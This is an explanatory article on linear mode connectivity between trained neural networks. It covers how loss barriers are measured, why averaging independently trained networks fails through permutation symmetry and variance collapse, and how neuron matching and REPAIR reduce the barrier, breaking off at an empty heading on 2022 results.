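# Linear mode connectivity: the loss barrier between independently trained neural networks, and why a shared pre-trained starting point removes it

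## What the loss barrier is and how it is measured

A neural network has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which determine what it computes. Each network can therefore be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Two networks of the same design, both trained to do a task well, are linearly mode connected if the networks on the straight line between them do it about as well. Researchers call a trained network with low loss a "mode". Most pairs of separately trained networks are not linearly mode connected, and the loss barrier measures how far short they fall.

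The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are on a set of examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. A run normally starts from random weights (random initialisation) and processes the examples in random order, often with random crops and mirror flips of each image (augmentation). The randomness from order and augmentation is called SGD noise. Independently trained networks start from different random weights and share no training. They end with different weights, but usually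 about the same loss.

Many networks today start training from pre-trained weights instead of random ones. A laboratory trains a network once on a large general dataset and saves the weights as a pre-trained checkpoint. Other people then fine-tune the network by continuing to train it from that checkpoint on their own tasks. Any number of fine-tuned networks can therefore start from exactly the same weights.

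### The straight line and its two definitions

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and weights A and B. Linear interpolation between them produces networks with weights (1 − a)A + aB, where a runs from 0 to 1. Setting a = 0 gives network A, a = 1 gives network B, and a = 1/2 gives the midpoint network, whose weights are the average of A and B. Researchers measure the loss of each interpolated network without further training.

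For independently trained networks, the loss rises and then falls along this line, often by a large amount. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random initialisations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, the test error reached 90% at the centre of the line, the same as random guessing. For two residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, the worst error on the line was 80% (ResNet-158) and 66% (a wide variant).

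Turning the hump into one number requires a baseline, and two baselines are in use. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the mean of the two ends from the highest value on the line:

barrier = max over a of L((1 − a)A + aB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract instead the value that a straight ramp between the two end losses would have at the same place:

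barrier = max over a of { L((1 − a)A + aB) − [(1 − a)L(A) + aL(B)] }

The two formulas agree when both endpoints have the same loss. They differ if, for example, the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at A to 0.4 at B. Measured from the mean of the endpoint losses, 0.3, the barrier is 0.1. Measured from the straight line between the endpoint losses, it is 0, because the loss never leaves that line. Entezari and colleagues chose the second measure because a loss that changes at a steady rate should not count as a barrier.

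The two formulas differ by at most half the difference between the end losses, because the ramp is never further than that from the mean. For a pair whose end losses differ by 0.02 and whose barrier is about 1, the formulas differ by at most 0.01, which is negligible. The choice matters when the barrier is small and the end losses are unequal, for example when one of two fine-tuned networks was trained with a poor learning rate. The peak above the mean can then be positive even if the loss never rises above the ramp. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), deals with this by stating the mean-based formula only for ends whose losses are about equal.

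### Loss or error, training or test

Many published "loss barriers" are measured in error, the share of examples the network gets wrong. Frankle and colleagues define theirs in error throughout. Loss can rise while error stays the same. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on that example. If the probability falls to 0.4 while no other class gets more than 0.06, the loss rises to about 0.92 but the answer is still correct. The loss can therefore have a barrier where the error has none. Error also has little room to rise once a network is guessing at random, whereas cross-entropy loss has no upper limit and is higher for a confident wrong answer than for a guess.

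Entezari and colleagues measured barriers on training data for pairs of networks trained from different initialisations, and the saturation is easy to see in their results. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
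| Convolutional, two layers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The figures appear to be in units of error, because the barriers for the two deep networks on the photographs almost exactly match the error from random guessing, which is 0.90 with ten classes and 0.99 with a hundred. A barrier of 0.90 here means that the two endpoint networks fit the training images almost perfectly, while the midpoint network does no better than random guessing. The barriers cannot be used to rank the deep networks against each other, because they are all at the maximum. The shallow networks on MNIST have a barrier of 0.02, so they are close to connected without any help.

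That ceiling is lower on test data. ResNet-18 misclassifies about 43% of CIFAR-100 test images before any averaging, so a midpoint network that guesses at random shows a barrier of about 0.56 on the test set, against 0.99 on the training set. The choice of data seems to matter little for small networks that are close to connected. Frankle and colleagues found essentially identical training and test barriers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the training barrier was slightly higher at every point they measured, and one of their networks, Inception-v3, met their standard for connectedness on test images but never on training images.

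### How many points, and how close to zero

The formulas take the maximum over a whole line, which contains infinitely many networks, so experiments evaluate only some of them. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced values of a and averaged over nine pairs (three initialisations, three pairs of runs from each). Entezari and colleagues define the barrier as the full maximum but report only the midpoint, averaged over five pairs, because the two differed by less than 0.0001 in their experiments. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) defines the barrier using only the midpoint.

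At a = 1/2, the linear ramp between the two endpoint losses equals their mean, so both definitions give the same midpoint barrier. Measuring only the midpoint can understate the full barrier, because the loss may peak elsewhere on the path, but it can never overstate it. The midpoint barrier can also be negative, when the averaged network's loss is lower than the mean of the two original networks' losses. The full barrier cannot be negative under either definition, because its maximum includes the endpoints.

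"Near zero" has no agreed meaning. The clearest threshold comes from Frankle and colleagues, who call a pair of networks connected if the error rises by less than 2 percentage points. They chose this margin to allow for noise and because it matches the rises that earlier work had accepted along curved paths. Loss barriers have no comparable threshold, but in a language model they can be converted into changes in probability. The loss there is the cross-entropy of the next word or word fragment, so a barrier of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct one has fallen by about a third on (geometric) average, and a barrier of 0.05 means a fall of about 5%.

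### Curved paths are a weaker finding

Two years before linear mode connectivity was named, two groups independently found that low-loss paths connect trained networks if the paths are allowed to bend. The loss barrier is measured along the straight line between two networks, so this finding does not show that the barrier is absent, though it is often quoted as if it did.

Garipov and colleagues kept the two trained networks fixed and connected them by a path of two straight segments that meet at a third point, the bend. At each training step, they picked a random position on the path, computed the loss of the network there, and moved the bend to lower that loss. One bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the whole path. The path is not unique. Two runs with the same pair of VGG-16 networks produced bends 29.6 apart in weight space, while the two networks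 were 50 apart.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) used a method from computational chemistry to find a path between trained networks. The method starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two networks. It moves each point to reduce the loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points do not all end up at the ends. It adds points wherever the loss peaks between neighbours. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the path was 0.032, against 0.016 at the ends, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The increase in loss is small compared with the loss of an untrained network on this task, which is 2.3.

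Their toy example gives one reason why bending the path helps. It has two small networks that are identical except that their two hidden neurons have swapped places. Both compute the same function, yet any path between them passes through networks that make mistakes. Adding a spare neuron makes it possible to avoid those mistakes. The spare becomes a copy of the first neuron, and the output layer switches to the copy. The first neuron is then unused, so it can change into the second without affecting the output. A few more such steps complete the swap. This path needs the spare neuron and has to change direction, so it can't be a straight line.

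A curved path shows that an optimiser with access to the training data can find some low-loss route between two networks. The networks along that route are newly trained, and none of them need resemble the average of the two endpoints. One-bend paths also show that linear connectivity is not transitive, because straight low-loss segments connect the network at the bend to both A and B, while the loss rises along the straight line from A to B. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended this result from single paths to low-loss regions of several dimensions that connect many independently trained networks.

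The original evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found that the training script released with the one-bend method uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so two runs start from identical weights. The resulting VGG-16 networks were strongly aligned (cosine similarity between 0.45 and 0.98, depending on the layer), whereas networks from different seeds were close to perpendicular. When they applied the method to a pair from different seeds, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15. It remains unclear which seeds the 2018 experiments used. The 2018 paper describes different initialisations, and the high error on the straight line doesn't rule out a shared start, since VGG-16 runs with a shared start and different SGD noise also have high error there. Tian and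 colleagues also reran the chain-of-points method four times on ResNet-20 and got peak training losses between 0.52 and 1.65. This conflicts less with the original results, because Draxler and colleagues warned that single runs can get stuck and replaced bad paths with detours through a third network.

Tian and colleagues' proposed replacement moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time. After each small move, it rescales the weights to preserve their variance and trains briefly until the loss is low again. On CIFAR-10, it kept the training loss below 0.1 for at least ten pairs each of a ResNet, a branching convolutional network and a small transformer, though the test loss rose along the ResNet path. One ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on a high-end processor. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the procedure to an image-generating diffusion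 model and to a small model that matches pictures with captions. They report only one pair of each, so the results show that such paths can exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights on five text collections and reordered one model's internal units to match the other's before joining them. The straight line between the models still had barriers in validation loss of 0.18 to 0.45, while a path with one trained bend reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. Low-loss paths also joined models trained with two different optimisers, AdamW and Muon, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. However, for a network with two hidden neurons, they prove that on suitably chosen data no zero-loss path, straight or curved, joins solutions of the kind AdamW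 favours to solutions of the kind Muon favours.

### The contrast with fine-tuned networks

Garipov and colleagues also connected two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Tian and colleagues point out that both were fine-tuned from one pre-trained model with different settings, which makes them much easier to connect. According to Crisostomi, networks trained from different random starts generally perform poorly when averaged, even if they share a task and architecture, while networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are linearly connected so much more often that practitioners routinely average them and keep the result.

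Averaging the weights of two low-loss networks with the same architecture usually produces another low-loss network if both were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, but a high-loss network if they were trained independently. The averaging is done the same way in both cases, and the averaged network itself is never trained.

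## Why averaging two independently trained networks breaks them

Averaging combines weights by position, so the weight that links neuron 3 of one layer to neuron 7 of the next in network A is averaged with the weight at the same place in network B. In independently trained networks, neurons at the same position usually do different jobs, so the average mixes unrelated weights. The averaged weights also produce weaker signals than the originals, and the weakening builds up from layer to layer until the last layers of a deep network hardly respond to the input.

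### Reordering neurons leaves the function unchanged

A neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result, usually ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The value before ReLU is the pre-activation, and the value after it is the activation. If the matrix W holds one row of weights per neuron and the vector b holds the biases, the layer turns an input x into the activations h = ReLU(Wx + b), and the next layer multiplies h by its own weight matrix V.

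Multiplying by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column, shuffles a list of numbers. Suppose we shuffle the layer's neurons:

W' = PW, b' = Pb, V' = VPᵀ

ReLU acts on each number separately, so the layer now outputs Ph, the same activations in a new order. The transpose Pᵀ undoes the shuffle, so the next layer computes VPᵀPh = Vh, as before. The network therefore computes the same function with different weights, a property called permutation symmetry.

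A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and the counts for different layers multiply. For 512 neurons, n! is about 10^1166, so a network with three such layers has about 10^3498 equivalent versions. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10^35160 for VGG-16 and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. The task does not favour any of these orders, so the one a run ends in depends on its random initial weights and SGD noise. Two independent runs therefore have practically no chance of ending in the same order, even if they learn identical neurons. A different order is enough to create a loss barrier. Entezari and colleagues noticed that a network and a randomly reordered copy of it are essentially never linearly connected (recounted in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite, 2024).

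### A barrier with two neurons

Let network A have one input, two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. Its input and output weights are both (1, −1), so it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Network B is A with its neurons swapped, so its input and output weights are both (−1, 1), and it also computes x.

Linear interpolation gives input weights (1 − a)(1, −1) + a(−1, 1) = (1 − 2a)(1, −1), and the same for the output weights. One factor of (1 − 2a) comes from each layer, so the interpolated network computes (1 − 2a)²x. On the inputs 1 and −1, with x as the target, the mean squared loss is:

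| a | Function computed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0 |
| 1/4 | x/4 | 0.5625 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 | x/4 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | x | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but the barrier between them is still 1 because all the weights of the midpoint network are 0. If we swap B's neurons back, B becomes identical to A and the barrier disappears. In real networks the right order is unknown. Neuron matching, covered in the next section, aims to find it.

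ReLU networks have another symmetry that can cause a barrier. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Take a version of network A with input weights (10, −10) and output weights (0.1, −0.1), and another with the two pairs exchanged. Both compute x, and their neurons are in the same order. But the midpoint network has weights of ±5.05 throughout and computes about 25.5x, giving a loss of about 600. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that these barriers have no upper limit, and that reordering the neurons between the last two layers does not always remove them. Limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the possible solutions, which may be why linear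 connectivity is still found in practice.

Independently trained networks learn partly different things, so they still differ after the neurons of one are reordered to match the other as closely as possible. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) trained two ResNet-50s on ImageNet and reordered the first-layer filters of one to match the other. Some filters had a nearly identical counterpart, and others had no close match. Across the networks they studied, the activations of a matched pair typically had a correlation of about 0.4.

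### What averaging does to one layer

The two-neuron example has a general counterpart that holds for any pair of networks. Take one layer, with weights W_A in network A and W_B in network B. For some input, let h_A and h_B be the activations that arrive at this layer in each network. Assume that everything has gone well so far, so that the midpoint network's layer receives exactly the average of h_A and h_B. It then computes

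½(W_A + W_B) · ½(h_A + h_B) = ¼(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + W_A h_B + W_B h_A)

The products W_A h_B and W_B h_A are cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other network's activations. Neither original network ever computes them. If we had run both networks and averaged what this layer produced, the result would have been ½(W_A h_A + W_B h_B). Subtracting one expression from the other gives

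midpoint output = ½(W_A h_A + W_B h_B) − ¼(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B)

So the midpoint layer outputs the average of the two layers' outputs, minus an error term. Biases do not contribute to the error, because the layer adds their average. At other points on the line, the error term's factor of ¼ becomes a(1 − a), which is largest at a = 1/2 and falls to 0 at the ends. This fits the usual shape of the barrier.

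The error term is nonzero only when the two networks differ in both weights and activations. It is zero in the first layer, since both networks receive the same input. In the output layer of the two-neuron example, the input x = 1 gives h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (0, 1). The average of the two outputs is 1. The error term is ¼ × (2, −2) · (1, −1) = 1, and subtracting it from the average leaves 0.

### When features average layer by layer

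Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, call the condition under which the error term vanishes commutativity. They require, in every layer and on every input in the dataset,

W_A h_A + W_B h_B = W_A h_B + W_B h_A

which rearranges to (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) = 0. Neither difference has to be zero. It is enough that the two weight matrices act alike on whatever direction the activations differ in. That is easier if the matrices are approximately low-rank, meaning that they respond strongly to only a few directions and nearly ignore the rest. Zhou and colleagues found this in the trained weights they examined, while weights early in training look much more like random matrices.

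The layer's output still has to pass through ReLU, and the average of two ReLU outputs is not always the ReLU of the average. Their companion condition, weak additivity, is that the two agree. With z_A and z_B as the pre-activations,

ReLU((1 − a)z_A + a z_B) = (1 − a)ReLU(z_A) + a ReLU(z_B)

For a single neuron, this holds when z_A and z_B have the same sign. It fails when the neuron is active in one network and inactive in the other. With pre-activations of 1 and −1, the ReLU of the average is 0, but the average of the ReLUs is 0.5. The ReLU of an average never exceeds the average of the ReLUs, so these errors always make the activation too low. In the two-neuron example, the midpoint network's hidden pre-activations are 0 on every input, so its activations are (0, 0) instead of the average (½, ½).

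If both conditions hold, the interpolated network's activations at every layer are the average of the two original networks' activations, weighted in the same proportions as the parameters. Zhou and colleagues call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. The first layer receives the same input in both networks, so the interpolated network's pre-activations there are exactly the average of theirs. Weak additivity preserves that average through ReLU. The second layer therefore receives averaged activations, as required by the derivation above, and commutativity removes its error term. The same steps repeat up to the output. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Zhou and colleagues' working definition allows a positive scaling factor at each layer.

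At the output layer, this makes the midpoint network equivalent to a logit ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their raw outputs. If both networks rank the correct class highest, so does their average. The midpoint network can therefore misclassify only examples that at least one of the two misclassifies, so if each has an error rate of at most ε, the midpoint's is at most 2ε.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network on MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. They obtained linearly connected pairs by splitting one training run into two after a short shared start or by neuron matching. For each test image and layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's activations and the weighted average of the two networks' activations. It was close to 1 in nearly all layers at interpolation weights of 0.25,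 0.5 and 0.75. The similarity between the two networks' own activations was clearly lower, so the result was not simply due to the networks being identical. For independently trained pairs without matching, the interpolated activations were much further from the average. The two conditions showed the same pattern. In connected pairs, the violation of commutativity was negligible compared with the differences in weights and in activations, and in unconnected ResNet-20 pairs it was far larger.

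A harsher test fed the activations of network A's first few layers directly into the remaining layers of network B, with no trained adapter in between.

| Network and dataset | Error of A and B | Error of the combined network, by where the cut falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.90%, 1.77% | 1.92% to 2.69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87%, 7.10% | 6.88% to 11.84% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.69%, 8.58% | 8.99% to 13.35% |

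Zhou and colleagues describe these error rates as close to those of the original networks, which is fair for cuts near the output, but a cut in the middle of VGG-16 raises the error by about 70%. The layers of two connected networks are similar enough to average but not fully interchangeable.

These results accurately describe the properties that let a pair of networks be averaged, but they explain less about why training produces such pairs. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be averaged without matching even though commutativity fails.

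### Signals shrink with depth

When the conditions fail, the most visible symptom is that activations stop varying from one image to the next. A neuron whose activation has zero variance across a set of images gives the same number for every image, so it passes on no information about them. Jordan and colleagues found that the variance in an interpolated network falls further below that of the two original networks as depth increases, a pattern they named variance collapse.

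Their explanation starts in the first layer, where the midpoint network's pre-activation is exactly the average of the two originals. Let X_A and X_B be the pre-activations of the same neuron in the two networks, each with variance 1, and let r be their correlation. Then

Var(½(X_A + X_B)) = ¼(1 + 1 + 2r) = (1 + r)/2

Identical neurons have r = 1 and keep all of their variance. Matched neurons with the typical correlation of 0.4 keep 70%, and unrelated neurons keep half. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's pre-activation is x in A and −x in B, so r = −1 and the averaged neuron's variance is 0.

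The formula is not exact in deeper layers, because the midpoint network's inputs there differ from those of both originals. Jordan and colleagues expected the reduction in variance to compound from layer to layer, though they could not prove it. If each layer removed 30% of the remaining variance, less than 3% would be left after ten layers. Their measurements roughly agree with this. For each layer, they added up the variances of the midpoint network's neurons and divided by the average total for the two originals. In a 35-layer fully connected network on MNIST, this ratio fell almost to 0 by the last layer even with matched neurons, and it fell faster without matching. In matched VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold by the final layers.

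The error term is why signal losses can compound across layers. If it were zero throughout and ReLU added no error of its own, every layer would output the plain average of the two originals, whose variance is (1 + r)/2 times theirs at any depth. That factor is at least half when neurons are uncorrelated or positively correlated, so a tenfold fall means that the midpoint network loses more signal at each layer. In the extreme case, each network's weights give 0 when applied to the other's activations, so the cross terms vanish and the error term removes exactly half of the average. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) gives the resulting activations at layer ℓ as 2^(1 − ℓ) times the average, which is about 1/500 by the tenth layer. Very wide networks, covered in a later section, come close to this case but can still classify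 well because the shrinkage is the same for every class.

In ordinary networks, the constant parts of the signal do not shrink at the same rate as the part that depends on the input. Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, split each layer's activation into a part that depends on the input and a part that comes only from the biases. The input-dependent part is reduced at every layer, while a bias added near the end is reduced only once or twice. Qu and Horvath trained two eight-layer networks without ReLU on MNIST and tracked both parts through the midpoint network. The input-dependent part faded towards 0, while the constant part grew and overtook it in the final layers. Networks with ReLU, including ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, behaved similarly, and the midpoint's outputs became largely independent of the image. This would explain why the midpoint between Garipov and colleagues' two VGG-16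 networks did no better than random guessing.

### Restoring the lost scale

The loss of variance can be measured and therefore corrected. Jordan and colleagues' method, REPAIR, rescales and shifts the pre-activations of each selected neuron or channel (the convolutional equivalent of a neuron) in the interpolated network. This makes their mean and standard deviation equal to the weighted averages of those in the two original networks. For a matched pair with correlation r = 0.4, the midpoint's standard deviation in the first layer is √0.7, or about 0.84, times the original, so REPAIR multiplies the signal by about 1.2.

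One version computes these factors from the variances and covariances of the original networks. It is exact only for the first layer, but it worked well on fully connected networks on MNIST. With neurons matched, midpoint networks of up to 27 layers reached over 90% accuracy, compared with only up to 6 layers without rescaling. This version was not enough for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The other version runs about 5,000 training images through the interpolated network, measures each channel's statistics directly, and builds the corrections into the weights without any gradient steps. Jordan and colleagues used this second version for the results below, all on pairs with matched neurons.

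| Network | Test images | Midpoint accuracy before | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | under 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% |

REPAIR removed nearly the whole barrier between the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, where the original networks reached 95.5% accuracy. On ImageNet, the midpoint was still 20.1 percentage points less accurate than the originals for ResNet-50 and 12.9 points less accurate for the double-width version.

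The two ResNet-20 rows differ only in their normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale. After training, batch normalisation (BatchNorm) applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel, so it passes any shrinkage in the activations on to the next layer. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) recomputes the scale for every input, which corrects part of the shrinkage. Jordan and colleagues think this also explains a disagreement between earlier papers. One group had found a barrier of 16 percentage points between standard ResNet-18s after careful matching, while Ainsworth and colleagues had found almost none between wide ResNets in which they had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm.

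The results for depth are the best evidence that compounding shrinkage causes much of the damage in matched networks. The barrier between matched VGG networks grew as depth increased from 11 to 19 layers, but after REPAIR it was small and roughly the same at every depth.

REPAIR shows that the midpoint network still carries useful information, but at the wrong scale. It does not make the original pair linearly mode connected, though reports of "barrier reduction" can give that impression. The repaired networks have different weights from those on the straight line between the pair, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction goes beyond strictly linear interpolation.

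Without neuron matching, much less of that information survives. Jordan and colleagues also applied REPAIR to unmatched pairs. It helped near the two ends of the line, but a good midpoint needed both matching and rescaling. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, the network computes x/4 at a = 1/4, and multiplying by 4 restores the right answer. At the midpoint it computes 0, and no rescaling can recover x.

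Sharma and colleagues found the same damage in pre-trained networks. They took two VGG-16 networks, pre-trained independently on the same large dataset, and fine-tuned them for different image-classification tasks. Merging the fine-tuned networks worked poorly, even after matching the neurons of the two pre-trained networks and reordering the fine-tuned ones to match. The merged network's activations moved further from those of the fine-tuned networks with each layer, and their variance no longer matched. Rescaling the merged network's activations separately for each task improved the results considerably. Networks of the same design fine-tuned from a single checkpoint merged much better on the same tasks, so pre-training prevents this damage only when the networks share the pre-trained weights.

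## Removing the barrier by matching neurons

Shuffling a network's neurons creates a loss barrier between the original and the shuffled copy, and undoing the shuffle removes the barrier. Neuron matching applies the same idea to independently trained networks. It keeps network A fixed, reorders network B's neurons to match A's as closely as possible, and then averages the two networks' weights. Reordering doesn't change the function B computes, but it moves B in weight space and so changes the straight line between B and A.

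### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for architectures above some minimum width, most networks SGD produces for a task can each be given one neuron order such that no barrier remains between any two of the reordered networks. If the conjecture is true, the many separate low-loss regions that SGD reaches are reordered copies of a single basin.

Testing the conjecture directly means searching through the possible neuron orders, and a layer of 16 neurons already has about 2 × 10^13 of them. A failed search also proves little, because it may have missed a good order. Entezari and colleagues therefore tested the conjecture indirectly. They randomly reordered the neurons of one trained network many times, which produced a set of networks for which the conjecture holds by construction. They then compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between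 independently trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks of different widths and depths, the two sets of barriers were almost the same size.

They also searched for good neuron orders with simulated annealing, which tries random reorderings and keeps those that lower the barrier. Searching over five networks hardly helped. Searching over two worked better, and on MNIST it removed the barrier completely for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and for those with two and four layers of 1,024 neurons. It never helped VGG or ResNet.

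Ainsworth and colleagues objected that independently trained networks could have barriers similar in size to those between shuffled copies, even if no reordering could remove them. The comparison is especially weak for VGG and ResNet, because both kinds of barrier are at the level of random guessing. But the search also failed on shuffled copies of these deep networks, for which a perfect order certainly exists, so its failure on these architectures is evidence of a weakness in the search and leaves the conjecture open.

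Entezari and colleagues proved one case of the conjecture, for networks with a single hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With h hidden neurons and d inputs, one network's neurons can be reordered so that the interpolated network's output differs from the interpolation of the two networks' outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d + 4)). For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound takes 2^1572 times as many neurons. The theorem shows how matching could work in principle, but it cannot explain why barriers vanish at widths that people can train.

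### Matching by activations

Ainsworth and colleagues' *Git Re-Basin* replaced the random search with three much better methods. One of them, activation matching, assumes that two neurons do the same job if they respond alike to the same images. It runs the training images through both networks and records the activations of each neuron in a layer. Let u_i be the list of activations for neuron i of network A and v_j the list for neuron j of network B. The method pairs the neurons so that the sum of the squared distances ‖u_i − v_j‖² within each pair is as small as possible.

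Expanding the square gives ‖u_i‖² + ‖v_j‖² − 2u_i·v_j. The first two terms add up to the same total for every pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of scores u_i·v_j. Finding it is a linear assignment problem, which means choosing one entry from each row and each column of a square table of scores to maximize their total. Standard algorithms solve it exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Each layer is a separate problem, because reordering one layer does not change the activations of any other. One pass through all or part of the training data is enough to compute the scores for every layer.

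### Matching by weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights closest to A's, which is the same as maximising the inner product of the two sets of weights.

Suppose that each network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Writing each neuron's two input weights and then its output weight, let A's neurons be (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 1, 2), and let B's be (−1, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The inner products are:

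| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| A2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| A3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

A1 and A2 both score highest with B2, but only one of them can be matched to it. The best total is 7 + 2 + 6 = 15 if B2 is matched to A1, 3 + 7 + 6 = 16 if it is matched to A2, and at most 8 if it is matched to A3. The best order for B is therefore B3, B2, B1. Reordering raises the total from 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 to 16 and cuts the squared distance between the two networks' weights from 17 to 3.

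With more hidden layers, the orders depend on each other. For a network with L weight matrices and no biases, the objective is to choose the permutation matrices P₁ to P_(L−1) that maximise

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨W_Lᴬ, W_LᴮP_(L−1)ᵀ⟩

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Every matrix except the first and last lies between two reordered layers, so its score depends on two unknown orders at once.

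Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard when there are two or more hidden layers, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, which is known to be NP-hard. In that problem, a planner places factories on sites so that the heaviest traffic travels the shortest distances. A single order P acts on both the rows and the columns of a matrix, and the planner minimises ⟨PCPᵀ, D⟩. A middle layer has two separate orders, P and Q, and the corresponding score is ⟨PXQᵀ, Y⟩. The proof sets X = C + λI and Y = D − λI, where I is the identity matrix. The expanded score contains the term −λ² tr(PQᵀ), and tr(PQᵀ) counts the neurons that P and Q send to the same place. If λ is large enough, every solution with P ≠ Q is worse than every solution with P = Q, so the best solution also solves the quadratic assignment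 problem. A fast exact method for weight matching would therefore solve that problem too.

Their practical method fixes the order of every layer except one. The scores for that layer then contain only known matrices:

scores = W_ℓᴬP_(ℓ−1)(W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_(ℓ+1)ᴬ)ᵀP_(ℓ+1)W_(ℓ+1)ᴮ

The first term compares the neurons' input weights and the second compares their output weights, as in the three-neuron example. The algorithm solves this assignment, moves to another layer, and repeats until no layer's order changes. It must stop because every change raises the total and the number of orders is finite. The final orders may not be the best overall, since improving them further could require changing several layers at once.

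The search took 3 seconds for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for a ResNet-50. In the few cases where Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network at random, the algorithm recovered the exact shuffle in three or four passes. Repeated passes are essential, since on ImageNet the midpoint of two matched ResNet-50s classified 51% of images correctly after the full search but only about 7% after a single pass.

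### Learning the order from the loss

Neither method uses the loss of the averaged network, which is what matters in the end. The third method trains the order of B's neurons to reduce that loss directly. An order cannot change by a small amount, so it has no gradient. Ainsworth and colleagues used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. They kept a set of unrestricted weights, which starts as a copy of A's. Each step finds the reordering of B closest to these weights, averages it with A and computes the loss of the averaged network. It then applies the gradient to the unrestricted weights, as if the rounding to an exact reordering had not happened. As the unrestricted weights change, the closest reordering changes too.

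The method's first step finds the reordering closest to A's weights, which is the weight-matching solution, and later steps improve on it. This method gave the lowest barriers of the three but took far more compute. Weight matching gave barriers nearly as low without using any data.

### What matching achieved by 2022

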